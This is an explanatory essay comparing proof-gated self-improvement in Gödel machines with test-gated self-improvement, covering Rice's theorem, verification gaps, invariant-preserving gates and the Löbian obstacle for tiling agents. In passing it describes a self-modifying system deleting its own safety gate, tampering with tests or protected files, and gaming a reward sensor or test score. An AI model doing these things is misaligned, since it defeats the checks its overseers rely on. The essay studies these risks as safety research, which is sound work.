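# Gödel machines and empirically tested self-improvement: what safety guarantees each can give

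## What it means to check a change before a system adopts it

A self-improving system is a program that can change itself and then keep running in its changed form. Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own code, tools, memory, training procedure or weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training). Two designs represent the extremes of how a system can check such changes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has found a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, instead tests each changed version of itself on programming tasks and uses the scores to decide whether to keep it.

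In both designs, the system proposes a change, the change is checked, and the system adopts or rejects it. The loop then repeats from whichever version was kept. The version in use is the incumbent, the changed version that may replace it is the candidate, and the rule or program that decides between them is the gate.

A gate can check a candidate change against a utility function or a specification. A utility function is the formal score that designers build a system to increase. Schmidhuber's typical example is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. A specification is a formal statement of what the system must do or must never do, such as "never write to this directory". A gate may have to check both, because a candidate can raise the utility and still break the specification.

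Repetition makes the loop harder to check than a single upgrade. If a gate admits a bad candidate in one round out of a hundred, the chance of at least one such mistake over two hundred independent rounds is about 87 percent. This is why much of the theory concerns invariants, properties that hold at the start and after every later step. To establish an invariant, one shows that the first version has the property and that the gate admits only candidates that keep it. By induction, every later version has it too. This proof assumes that the gate does not change, so it fails if a candidate can edit the gate.

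### Proof and test

A proof begins with a model, which is a formal description of the program, the machine that runs it and the inputs it may receive. One then applies fixed rules to derive that a statement holds in every case the model allows, even if there are infinitely many. A test runs the real system on chosen cases and records what happens. It doesn't need a model, so errors in a model can't affect the result, but it gives no direct information about untested cases.

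A program that keeps changing can pass every test at every stage and still fail on every untested input. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) constructs an example in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. At stage *t*, the test set consists of the numbers from 0 to *t*, and the program answers correctly on those numbers and wrongly on every larger one, so the pass rate stays at 100 percent forever. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that such a sequence is unlikely to arise by accident. It also depends on fitting the program to test cases known in advance. If testers instead draw the cases at random after the candidate is final, the construction no longer works, and passing *n* independent cases without a failure shows, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate on cases of that kind is below roughly 3/*n*. Three thousand passes with no failures are therefore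 evidence of a failure rate below about one in a thousand on inputs like those sampled, but very weak evidence about inputs that an adversary picks.

A proof can fail to hold in practice when its mathematical model differs from the machine that runs the system. Verifiers of neural networks usually treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. The order of operations can therefore change the result. With rounding downwards in double precision, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in one particular computing environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The attack requires someone who knows the environment and wants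 to mislead the verifier. That is a strong assumption for ordinary software, but a weaker one for a system that writes its candidate changes on the same machines that will later run them.

One version of zlib, a widely used compression library, has been checked by both proof and testing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) describes fuzzing this version, which had been verified in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to break it. Across 105 million executions, the application code showed no memory errors, but the fuzzing found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker stall the program, and nobody had written a specification against that. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code whose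 correctness the proofs assume.

The proved part held up, and the problems were at its boundary. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, found something similar in two cryptographic libraries with formally verified parts: of thirteen vulnerabilities that had escaped verification, nine were in unverified code, and one of those nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. A user who hears only that a library "is verified" can't tell which parts of it were verified.

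### What Rice's theorem rules out

A well-known result gives reason to doubt that proof can serve as a gate at all. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never outputs a forbidden command" is such a property, and so is nearly everything one would want to know about a candidate.

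Suppose a perfect checker for forbidden commands existed. Take any program A and any input, and write a new program T that runs A on that input, discards the result, and then outputs a forbidden command. T outputs the command if and only if A halts, so checking T would determine whether A halts on that input. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for all programs and inputs, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

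Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that returns the correct yes or no for every program. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, which programmers write routinely. Unlike the perfect checker that the theorem excludes, a gate can also return "not shown" and keep the current version. Schmidhuber answers the objection in this way, saying that the Gödel machine ignores any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove.

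A checker is sound if it never approves a bad candidate, and complete if it approves every good one. A gate that accepts only proved candidates is sound, as far as its model and proof checker are right, but incomplete, because it will reject good candidates that lack a proof. This slows progress, and in the worst case a sound gate rejects everything and the system never changes. Testing tends instead to approve bad candidates. Szász and colleagues point out that a search for counterexamples which approves whenever it finds none is complete but not sound, because it passes every candidate with no bad cases and also any whose bad cases it missed. That applies to yes-or-no requirements, but when performance scores are noisy, a test can also reject a good candidate by chance.

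*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to system design. By Rice's theorem, it is undecidable whether an arbitrary AI program always satisfies a given judge, a function that approves or disapproves each output. But one can build infinitely many systems that provably satisfy the judge by starting with components proven to satisfy it and combining them through operations that preserve this property. In the paper's simplest design, the judge checks each output of the model, and if it disapproves, the system returns a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. The guarantee holds only if the model always halts, and the design requires extra computation and reduces accuracy somewhat.

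That design is also a counterexample to a stronger claim in Gumbau Mezquita's preprint, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can carry a certificate of lasting safety. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to show that, under certain technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether safety survives the next step of self-modification, and infers the claim from this result. In the design, a fixed filter sits at the exit, the system can rewrite whatever lies behind it, and a time limit makes every version halt. The system's behaviour can therefore keep changing indefinitely while every version provably satisfies the judge. The theorem does rule out a certificate for unrestricted change, but here no candidate may touch the filter.

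### Which questions have a mechanical answer

A question is decidable if some program answers it correctly, yes or no, in every case. It is semi-decidable if some program always confirms a true "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". A gate might face questions that are decidable, only semi-decidable, or neither.

| Question | Status | How to answer it, or what stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
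| Is this text a valid proof in a given formal system? | Decidable | Check each line against the axioms and rules |
| Is a protected file unchanged? | Decidable | Compare it with a stored copy |
| Does a program halt on a given input within N steps? | Decidable | Run it for N steps |
| Can a finite-state model reach a forbidden state? | Decidable | Search all the states, which may be too many in practice |
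| Can a piecewise-linear neural network exceed given output bounds on a given range of inputs? | Decidable but costly | Solve many systems of linear inequalities |
| Does some proof of a statement exist? | Semi-decidable in general | Generate all proofs one after another and wait |
| Does an arbitrary program have a given non-trivial behavioural property? | Undecidable | Rice's theorem |
| Does a system do what people intend? | Not yet a formal question | Someone must first write the intention down |

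The row on neural networks shows that a decidable question can still be impractical to answer. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we fix which of the two each unit does, the network becomes a system of linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. Going through all the combinations settles the question, but *k* units give up to 2ᵏ combinations. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired earlier flawed proofs that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no one knows a method that is fast in every case and most computer scientists expect none. The problem remains hard even for a network with a single hidden layer and a single output, and the known algorithms do not scale to large networks. Checking every input is also impractical. Melo and colleagues note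 that a network with an input of *L* bits has 2ᴸ possible inputs, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 bits.

Checking a proof is also very different from finding one. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a machine can therefore always determine whether a given list is a proof. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing this with a test for whether a statement has a proof, which formal systems of any strength usually lack. The search for a proof may be long, complex and unreliable, but a gate can leave it to an untrusted program because a small, simple checker can examine whatever the program returns.

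Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency from its own axioms, though mathematicians may still establish it by other means. This theorem and the closely related Löb's theorem limit self-modification when the current system must show that a proposed replacement reasoning from the same axioms can be trusted.

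In the last row of the table, unlike the others, no theorem rules out a solution and no algorithm helps find one. A gate compares a candidate with a specification that people wrote. Melo and colleagues show how to guarantee that every output passes the judge, but they name defining the judge as the main practical difficulty. In one of their examples, an image classifier should output the probability that a picture contains a cat. Clipping the output to the range from 0 to 1 provably enforces that range, but a classifier that mistakes every dog for a cat would also satisfy it. Test scores have the same weakness, because a system under pressure to raise its score may do so without doing what the score was meant to measure, a problem called objective hacking.

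### Four questions to put to any gate

Calling a change "verified" or "tested" does not explain what the check guarantees unless the claim also specifies the property checked, the range of inputs covered and, if the claim is statistical, the error rate. For example, a proof that a candidate change increases expected reward does not establish that the change leaves a protected file alone.

A guarantee depends on assumptions, which careful projects write down. The Ethereum Foundation documents a verification effort that translates constraints written in Rust into Lean and compares them with a formal specification of the RISC-V processor instructions. Its list of what must be trusted includes the specification, the tools that translate both sides into Lean, any later processing of the translated material, the wording of the theorems and their axioms, and Lean's runtime wherever a program is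 executed. An error in any of these can result in a valid proof of something other than the intended claim. Relying on a test means assuming that the sampled cases resemble later use and that the candidate did not have the answers.

In the zlib case, the gate did not measure the possibility of stalling the program. Similarly, a self-modifying system scored only on solved programming tasks can lose some other good quality, such as its readiness to refuse a harmful request, without any change in its score.

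The checker is also a program and has defects of its own. For example, Openwall (2026) carried a report of a bug that affected every version of Lean 4 up to and including 4.31.0. Ordinary software maintenance deals with such defects, but self-modification adds the danger that a candidate alters the gate, reads the test data or overwrites the stored copy of the protected file. If the candidate has write access to any of these, it may pass because it tampered with them.

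## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, published the design of the Gödel machine in September 2003 and revised it until December 2006. The program has two parts, which take turns running on one computer. The initial policy reads inputs from the outside world and chooses actions. Any ordinary learning algorithm can serve as this policy. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the program and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. Once it finds both, the computer runs the rewrite, which may replace the policy, the searcher or both.

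### The goal and the axioms

The computer has one life, which lasts *T* cycles. At each cycle its whole memory, including the program, is a string of bits called the state *s*. A typical utility function is the expected total reward from the present cycle *t* to the last:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

Here *Env* is the state of the environment, *r*(*t*) is the reward received as input in cycle *t*, and E is the average over the ways the environment may react. Because *s* contains the program, the value of *u* depends on which program is running. Time spent on proofs counts too, since searching for them uses up cycles of the machine's lifetime. Designers may choose a different function, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average.

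The single life is also one of Schmidhuber's reasons for wanting proofs. If the value of a behaviour is the reward it earns over a lifetime, a direct test of it takes a lifetime, and the machine could test one program and no more. A proof can predict the result of a test that there is no time to run. (Later systems test on short tasks instead, and have to assume that success on these predicts success in the long run.)

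Every proof starts from axioms that the designers write into the initial program. They come in six kinds:

| Kind of axiom | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory from one cycle to the next | A 64-bit instruction pointer goes up by one each cycle unless a jump is due |
| Reward | What inputs are worth, and what computation and actions cost | The total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits read 11 |
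| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | The world follows some unknown probability distribution from a stated set |
| Uncertainty | Probability theory, arithmetic and the handling of bit strings | The standard axioms of probability |
| Initial state | The memory at cycle 1, including the program | Bits 7 to 9 read 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | Maximise the expected total reward given above |

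The initial-state axioms can describe the program that contains them without harmful circularity because, as Schmidhuber points out, a program can print its own text. The environment axioms involve the most guesswork. They may assume only that the environment follows "some computable probability distribution", or they may assume that it evolves in a wholly predictable way. Stronger assumptions let the machine prove more, but they do more damage if they are false.

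### From the axioms to a rewrite

The searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, whose output is a proof. A proof technique can read any part of memory but has only a scratch area to write in freely. For the rest it has six special instructions:

- **get-axiom** appends an axiom to the current proof.
- **apply-rule** applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems and appends the result. If the rule does not fit, the technique stops.
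- **state2theorem** reads a part of memory and appends a theorem that records what stood there at a given cycle.
- **delete-theorem** removes a theorem to free memory.
- **set-switchprog** copies a piece of the scratch area into a place called *switchprog*, which holds the candidate rewrite.
- **check** tests whether the last theorem in the proof justifies running that candidate.

A technique's instructions can add only axioms, valid inferences and observations to the proof, so the technique cannot produce an invalid proof and the machine needs no separate verifier.

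The Gödel machine can use test results in a proof by running a program, recording the output and turning that record into a premise with state2theorem. Schmidhuber remarks that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. A recorded output describes only the past, so a proof about the future also needs an environment axiom, and its conclusion is only as reliable as that axiom.

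The search proceeds in phases. Each technique *w* has a probability *P*(*w*), which is higher for shorter techniques. In phase *i* the searcher takes each technique with probability at least 2⁻ⁱ, runs it for at most 2ⁱ·*P*(*w*) steps, and then undoes its scratch work. A technique that needs *f* steps to produce a proof therefore succeeds after roughly *f* / *P*(*w*) total search steps. Schmidhuber shows that this is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. With 50 possible instructions, a ten-instruction technique has probability 50⁻¹⁰, so the search takes about 10¹⁷ times as long as running that technique alone. The machine can reduce such factors by rewriting its own searcher, but only after the slow search has found the first proof.

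The theorem that check looks for is the target theorem:

*u*(*s*(*t*₁) with *switchbit* = 1, *Env*(*t*₁)) > *u*(*s*(*t*₁) with *switchbit* = 0, *Env*(*t*₁))

The *switchbit* is one bit of memory. If it is 1 at cycle *t*₁, control passes to the candidate, and if it is 0, the current program keeps running and searching for other rewrites. The target theorem states that switching yields more utility than continuing the current program and its search. The cycle *t*₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. The check instruction makes sure that enough cycles remain before *t*₁, sets the bit, waits until *t*₁ has passed and hands control to the candidate. The initial program contains no other way to set the bit or start a candidate.

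### What "globally optimal" covers

According to Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, if the machine makes a rewrite because it has proved a target theorem, then starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one later. This holds for any formal utility function, provided the axioms are consistent. The result addresses the concern that the machine might miss a better improvement by taking the first one it can prove.

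The proof compares the machine's two options at *t*₁, which are to run the present candidate or to continue searching. The utility of continuing already takes into account every rewrite the searcher would later find, including the rewards it would bring and the time needed to find it. If one of these rewrites were good enough, and would be found soon enough, to be worth waiting for, continuing would have the higher utility. The target theorem would then be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

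For that last step to hold on a real machine, everything the machine's axioms imply about utility must be true. Consistency is not enough, because it means only that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. Consistent axioms can still be false of the actual computer, for example by giving the wrong duration for one instruction. A target theorem derived from them may then be false too, and the rewrite may be harmful.

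"Global" optimality is also relative to what the machine's current proof searcher would find, given its axioms and the time left. Suppose a candidate rewrite would earn 110 units of reward over the machine's remaining life and would overwrite the proof searcher. If the current searcher is so slow that continuing is worth only 100, the target theorem is true and the switch is globally optimal. If the machine instead had a better searcher that would soon find a rewrite worth 190, continuing would be worth nearly 190, and the target theorem would be false for the same candidate. The global optimality theorem does not compare the candidate with the best possible program, and it does not guarantee that the machine will ever prove a target theorem.

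Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version, with ≥ in place of >, in which the machine may make any change that provably does not lower its utility. This matters for safety because the machine could then remove a safeguard whenever doing so leaves the expected reward unchanged.

### A subroutine made twice as fast

Some target theorems are easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one subroutine of the proof searcher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine has 10¹² cycles left to run. The subroutine takes 1,000 cycles, and the searcher calls it once every 10,000 cycles, or about 100 million more times. The rewrite cuts each call to 500 cycles, and installing it takes 2 million cycles.

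- Saving: 100,000,000 × 500 = 50,000,000,000 cycles
- Cost: 2,000,000 cycles

The rewrite saves 25,000 times as many cycles as it uses, which is 5 percent of the machine's remaining life. It recovers the cycles it used after 4,000 calls, or 40 million cycles. If the machine had less time left than that, the rewrite would not be worth making.

A full proof needs two further steps. First, the axioms must imply that freed cycles lead to more reward, say because the policy can use them to finish more tasks, and that working faster never reduces it. Second, the proof must show that waiting is worse than rewriting now. That is true here because the rewrite changes only speed, so the new version can still find whatever the old one would have found, and after the first 40 million cycles it is ahead of where the old one would have been. The machine only has to prove which option has the higher utility,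 without calculating either utility.

### A guarantee about utility, not safety

The design described so far has no explicit safety requirement. The machine proves that a rewrite raises *u*, and this proof takes account of what the designers care about only if they have correctly written it into *u*.

Under the reward axiom in the table, the total rises by 3 whenever two input bits read 11. If the builders of a delivery robot connected those bits to a sensor that detects a parcel on a doorstep, a rewrite that made the robot put down and pick up the same parcel all day might raise the total faster than delivering parcels to customers. A proof of this would be valid, because the axioms assign value to the bits and include no parcels or customers. Schmidhuber assumes in this example that only external inputs can change the two bits, so the program cannot write 11 into its own memory, but this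 does not restrict what the robot does to the sensor from outside.

Designers can add penalties, and Schmidhuber mentions punishing a robot that bumps into an obstacle. But a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty. If a forbidden act carries a penalty of 10 units and a rewrite that commits it once gains 15 units elsewhere, the rewrite raises utility and the machine may adopt it. Maximizing expected reward can also favor a rewrite that risks disaster. A rewrite with a 99 percent chance of raising the lifetime reward from 100 to 200, and a 1 percent chance of destroying the machine and earning nothing, has an expected value of 198. A utility function based on the worst case would reject that gamble, but it might also reject nearly every other rewrite.

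The machine may even change its own utility function and target theorem, provided that it first proves the new ones better according to the old ones. This rules out the crudest form of cheating, in which the machine installs a utility function that assigns it imaginary rewards. In *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) make this safeguard explicit by distinguishing the evaluating state, which is the program as it stands, from the state under evaluation. They always take the utility function from the evaluating state. Otherwise, they warn, the machine could rewrite its utility function in arbitrary and even harmful ways.

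This protection applies to one comparison at a time, because once the machine adopts a new utility function, it uses that function to assess the next candidate. Replacing a utility function can score higher under that same function than keeping it. Suppose computing *u* exactly takes half the machine's time, and a rough substitute gives the same answers in every situation the axioms allow. The machine gains by switching to the substitute, but if the axioms left out some situation, the machine no longer has the original function to correct the result.

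The machine can also replace its proof searcher. Schmidhuber notes that in an environment where reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its slower software, including the searcher. He expects that in many cases it will instead keep the searcher and speed up parts of it. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, repeats that even rewrites that destroy the proof searcher are globally optimal with respect to the utility function. That follows from the theorem, but because such rewrites are allowed, the rule "no change without a proof" binds the initial program and binds later versions only if earlier rewrites left it in place.

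Schmidhuber argues that the first proof also guards against destructive later changes, because the utility of a switch includes everything that follows from it, including later rewrites. One proof therefore covers all the levels of self-improvement. This is correct as a statement about expected utility if the axioms are true, but a great deal then depends on that proof. A machine that deletes its gate in a rewrite loses the chance to reject a bad change in the next round, so it depends entirely on the axioms having been right the first time.

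### A gate that proves a safety invariant

Designers can also build a gate that accepts a rewrite only with a proof of a safety property. For example, a program that buys computing time might be required never to spend more than 100 credits in total across all its versions. Its memory holds a counter called *spent*, and prices are never negative. If *spent* + *price* is at most 100, the program pays and adds the price to *spent*; otherwise it refuses the purchase. The invariant is that *spent* never exceeds 100, and establishing it takes three proofs.

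1. The property holds at the start. The first version begins with *spent* = 0.
2. Every step preserves it. If *spent* is at most 100 before a step of the program, it is at most 100 afterwards, whatever the prices and other inputs may be.
3. The successor keeps the same gate. A candidate contains an exact copy of the gate and has no means of altering it, and installing the candidate leaves the counter at its present value.

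For the rule above, the second proof has two cases. If the program buys, the new value of *spent* is the sum it has just compared with 100. If it refuses, *spent* does not change. The third proof extends the result to the next version and, by induction, to every later version, including those nobody foresaw.

A candidate that only looks for cheaper sellers passes. One that checks the price against the cap and then pays a delivery fee on top fails. With 95 credits spent, a price of 4 is acceptable, but a fee of 3 brings the total to 102. Another candidate might reset the counter to zero when it is installed. *Spent* would then never exceed 100, yet the program could spend 100 credits per version, so the third requirement has to mention the counter. The hardest case to notice is a candidate that obeys the cap itself but contains a gate that accepts everything, because the next version might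 overspend.

If prices are whole credits, *spent* has only 101 permitted values, so a computer can check this example by going through them all. For a larger program, the person or machine that writes the candidate has to supply a proof that the gate can check.

The check instruction could require both a target theorem and a proof of the invariant for each rewrite. But requiring the gate to stay the same conflicts with the original design. Schmidhuber's argument for the machine's advantage over earlier methods depends on all of its software being modifiable, because a fixed component keeps its inefficiencies forever. The spending gate works because one component stays fixed. A compromise would be to let a candidate replace the gate with another that is provably as strict, but that raises the problem of whether a machine can rely on proofs that its successor will make in the same formal system.

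An invariant also leaves out much that matters. A program that never buys anything satisfies the cap but is useless. And because the proof covers only the counter, a seller who charges more than the announced price can push the real spending over 100 while the counter stays below it. Steunebrink has since worked on Holon, a different design in which preserving properties is central. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) describe the principles of this system, which is meant to reason about a whole from the properties of its parts. They hold that such a system must have some way to determine whether a desired property can be preserved, and they see obvious implications for safety.

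### Limits and replies

A Gödel machine has to ignore some improvements because no proof from its axioms exists, and others because the proofs are too long for its memory or remaining life. Schmidhuber grants that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem, in which case it runs its initial program for its whole life. He argues that people cannot do much either where no proof exists.

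That reply seems too quick. Engineers routinely adopt improvements because they worked in trials, accepting that some will turn out to be mistakes, and they often do much better than if they had waited for a proof. Schmidhuber could correctly answer that his axioms include probability theory, so the machine can prove that a change is better on average given the trial results. But someone must then supply assumptions about the environment that are both true and strong enough for the machine to find such a proof in time, and the paper doesn't specify which assumptions a practical machine should have.

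Schmidhuber concedes that only improvements that are trivial in the sense of Rice's theorem may be provably useful, but he argues that this sense has little to do with what scientists regard as trivial. Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. If its lifetime and memory are finite, one could in principle settle any question about a candidate's behaviour by checking every possible course of events. In practice there are far too many to check, as there are with a neural network's inputs, so a usable proof must cover them with a general argument. In a popular account for Serious Science, Schmidhuber also explains that any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine once loaded with the right software, and that a Gödel machine is no more powerful than a Turing machine.

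The hardware axioms describe a computer that makes no errors, but real hardware makes some. Schmidhuber accepts this and suggests a probabilistic Gödel machine, in which formal statements, including theorems, are true only with some probability. He thinks this may be the most realistic approach. It would weaken the guarantee, since each rewrite would carry a small chance of being a mistake, and those chances would accumulate over many rewrites, much as they do with tests. The procedure for verifying proofs would also have to allow for errors, including its own, and he does not work out how.

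Another objection is that automated theorem proving is very hard. Schmidhuber answered in 2006 that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, already depended heavily on automated search, and that people and machines face the same fundamental limits when a proof is hard to find. But people devised the strategy of the four colour proof and used the computer to work through a very large number of cases. A Gödel machine would have to devise both the rewrite and the strategy for proving it useful.

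### How far anyone has got in building one

No one appears to have published an account of a complete Gödel machine, meaning a program that proved a target theorem about itself and then carried out the rewrite. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber came closest to describing one, and in 2012 they still called it an "ongoing actual implementation".

Much of Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's chapter deals with a problem that the original design covers only briefly. To prove something about its own future, a program must be able to read what it is about to do, and most modern programming languages hide that information. They use a continuation, which lists the computations still to come. If the program is to do A, and then C or D depending on the result of B, the continuation contains A and the choice, but not yet the contents of C or D. They specify a very small language in which the program, its variables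 and its continuation are all ordinary data that the program can inspect and change. The interpreter needs only 21 basic functions. The specification includes the number of memory allocations each function performs, because a machine needs these numbers to reason about its own resources. One step took about 20 nanoseconds on a PC from 2009, so the program had some fifty million opportunities per second to stop and examine itself.

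The program cannot rewrite the system's basic functions. In principle, a program could modify its interpreter, the interpreter of that interpreter, and so on, but Steunebrink and Schmidhuber observe that the regress has to end somewhere, if only at the processor's instruction set. They fixed the basic functions to keep the system simple and fast, but this fixed layer is also where one would want to put a safety gate.

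The chapter also describes a way to establish a target theorem without deriving it line by line from axioms. The machine generates a candidate, copies its present state, and uses the copy to simulate what happens with and without the switch. It stops when it can show that the inequality is true or false, or when the time for the switch has passed. This closely resembles testing, but the machine must still show that the inequality holds before it switches.

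A year later Steunebrink described the state of the project in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. The platform, Sleight, existed by then. It consisted of a compiler and a virtual machine on which a process could alter itself or other processes at any moment. A process could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine. Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved, but he was still working on how to encode the system's exact behaviour in a program that the system itself runs. He named Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they would have to reason about running, resource-limited code that included the prover itself.

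Steunebrink also told Muehlhauser that when an agent modifies its own software there may be "no way back", so it has to be very sure of what it is doing. But he was not optimistic that one could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait. He thought researchers might have to spend a lot of time with their systems as they grew, test them occasionally and correct them where necessary. He was also working on a second architecture along those lines.

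## Tiling agents and the problem of trusting an equally strong successor

A machine that is allowed to replace its own gate has to judge the proofs that the new gate will accept before anyone has found them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent "tiles" if it approves successors built on its own pattern, which in turn approve successors of the same kind. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport define the term for properties. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no motive to change them over time.

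Yudkowsky and Herreshoff add a condition they call the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The incumbent must be able to approve the successor without predicting what it will do. If the incumbent could predict every action, the successor would hardly be more capable, and there would be little point in building it. The incumbent therefore has to base its approval on general facts about how the successor chooses. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, calls this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection" and lists it among four problems in designing highly reliable agents.

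### An agent that acts only on proof

Let T be a formal system that contains Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The agent has a goal G and takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves G. One of its possible actions is to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T.

Write □φ for "T proves φ" and does(*b*) for "the successor takes action *b*". The incumbent's reasoning would run as follows.

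1. For every action *b*, does(*b*) → □(does(*b*) → G). The incumbent can prove this by reading the successor's code, which moves the motors only after a checker has accepted a proof.
2. The incumbent wants to conclude that does(*b*) → G for every *b*.
3. To get there it needs □(does(*b*) → G) → (does(*b*) → G). In words: if T proves that this action works, then it works.
4. With that step, the rest is easy. If the successor takes *b*, line 1 gives a proof in T that *b* works, line 3 turns the proof into a fact, and G follows.
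5. If the successor is also certain to act, building it achieves G, and the incumbent's own rule permits it.

Line 3 is a case of the general scheme □φ → φ, "if T proves φ, then φ". The scheme looks harmless, since anyone who relies on T already believes it. Because the incumbent can't foresee which action *b* the successor will choose, it needs the scheme for every action the successor might choose.

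### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the relevant result in 1955: T proves □φ → φ only for those statements φ that it already proves. The proof uses three facts about provability, which Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists among the conditions for the theorem:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because T can verify the proof.
- (b) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because one can join two proofs together.
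- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ, which is fact (a) established inside T.

It also needs a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers gives such a sentence for any φ.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | Construction of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Line 1 and (a) |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Line 2 and (b) |
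| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Line 3 and (b) |
| 5 | □L → □□L | (c) |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Line 8 and construction of L |
| 10 | □L | Line 9 and (a) |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

Line 7 is the only assumption, and the first six lines hold for any φ. If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would do so for "0 = 1", and line 11 would then be a proof of 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove, for every φ, that φ is true if the system proves it. The same substitution gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove 0 = 1.

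The incumbent can therefore use T to take the third step of its reasoning only for actions that T can already prove will work, and it does not need to trust a successor about those. It cannot take that step for unforeseen actions, which were the reason for building a successor. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, remains even if T is sound and the incumbent knows every line of the successor's code.

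*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that the problem arises even before an agent hands over control. Suppose the agent builds an assistant that only proves theorems, and the assistant reports that it has proved A, the statement the agent needs before it may act. The agent now knows that T proves A, but it can't infer A. It has to get the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows the check will succeed. The same problem can arise without an assistant, when the agent has a short argument that a proof of A exists but the proof itself is astronomically long.

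Designers can patch these two cases by letting the agent act on "T proves A" wherever it may act on A. Weaver gives other cases that this patch doesn't fix. The agent might prove "A, or T proves A" without being able to prove either half. Or it might know that T proves A(*n*) for each number *n*, and still be unable to conclude that A(*n*) holds for all *n*. No consistent system of this strength can always draw that conclusion. T can prove that, for each number *g*, T proves "*g* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". If *g* encodes no such proof, a finite calculation confirms it. If *g* does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then conclude that no *g* encodes such a proof, it would have proved its own consistency.

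A different patch fails much more dangerously because it lets every action through the gate. It defines an action as acceptable if the action is safe or if T proves it acceptable. This seems only to let the gate follow a chain of proofs down to a proof of safety. But the definition also implies, for every action, that if T proves the action acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every action acceptable.

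### Successors with weaker systems

An agent that reasons in a stronger formal system can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker one. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, because T₃ includes the axioms stating that whatever T₂ proves is true. That successor can approve one in T₁, which can approve one in T₀. The agent in T₀ cannot approve a successor as strong as itself.

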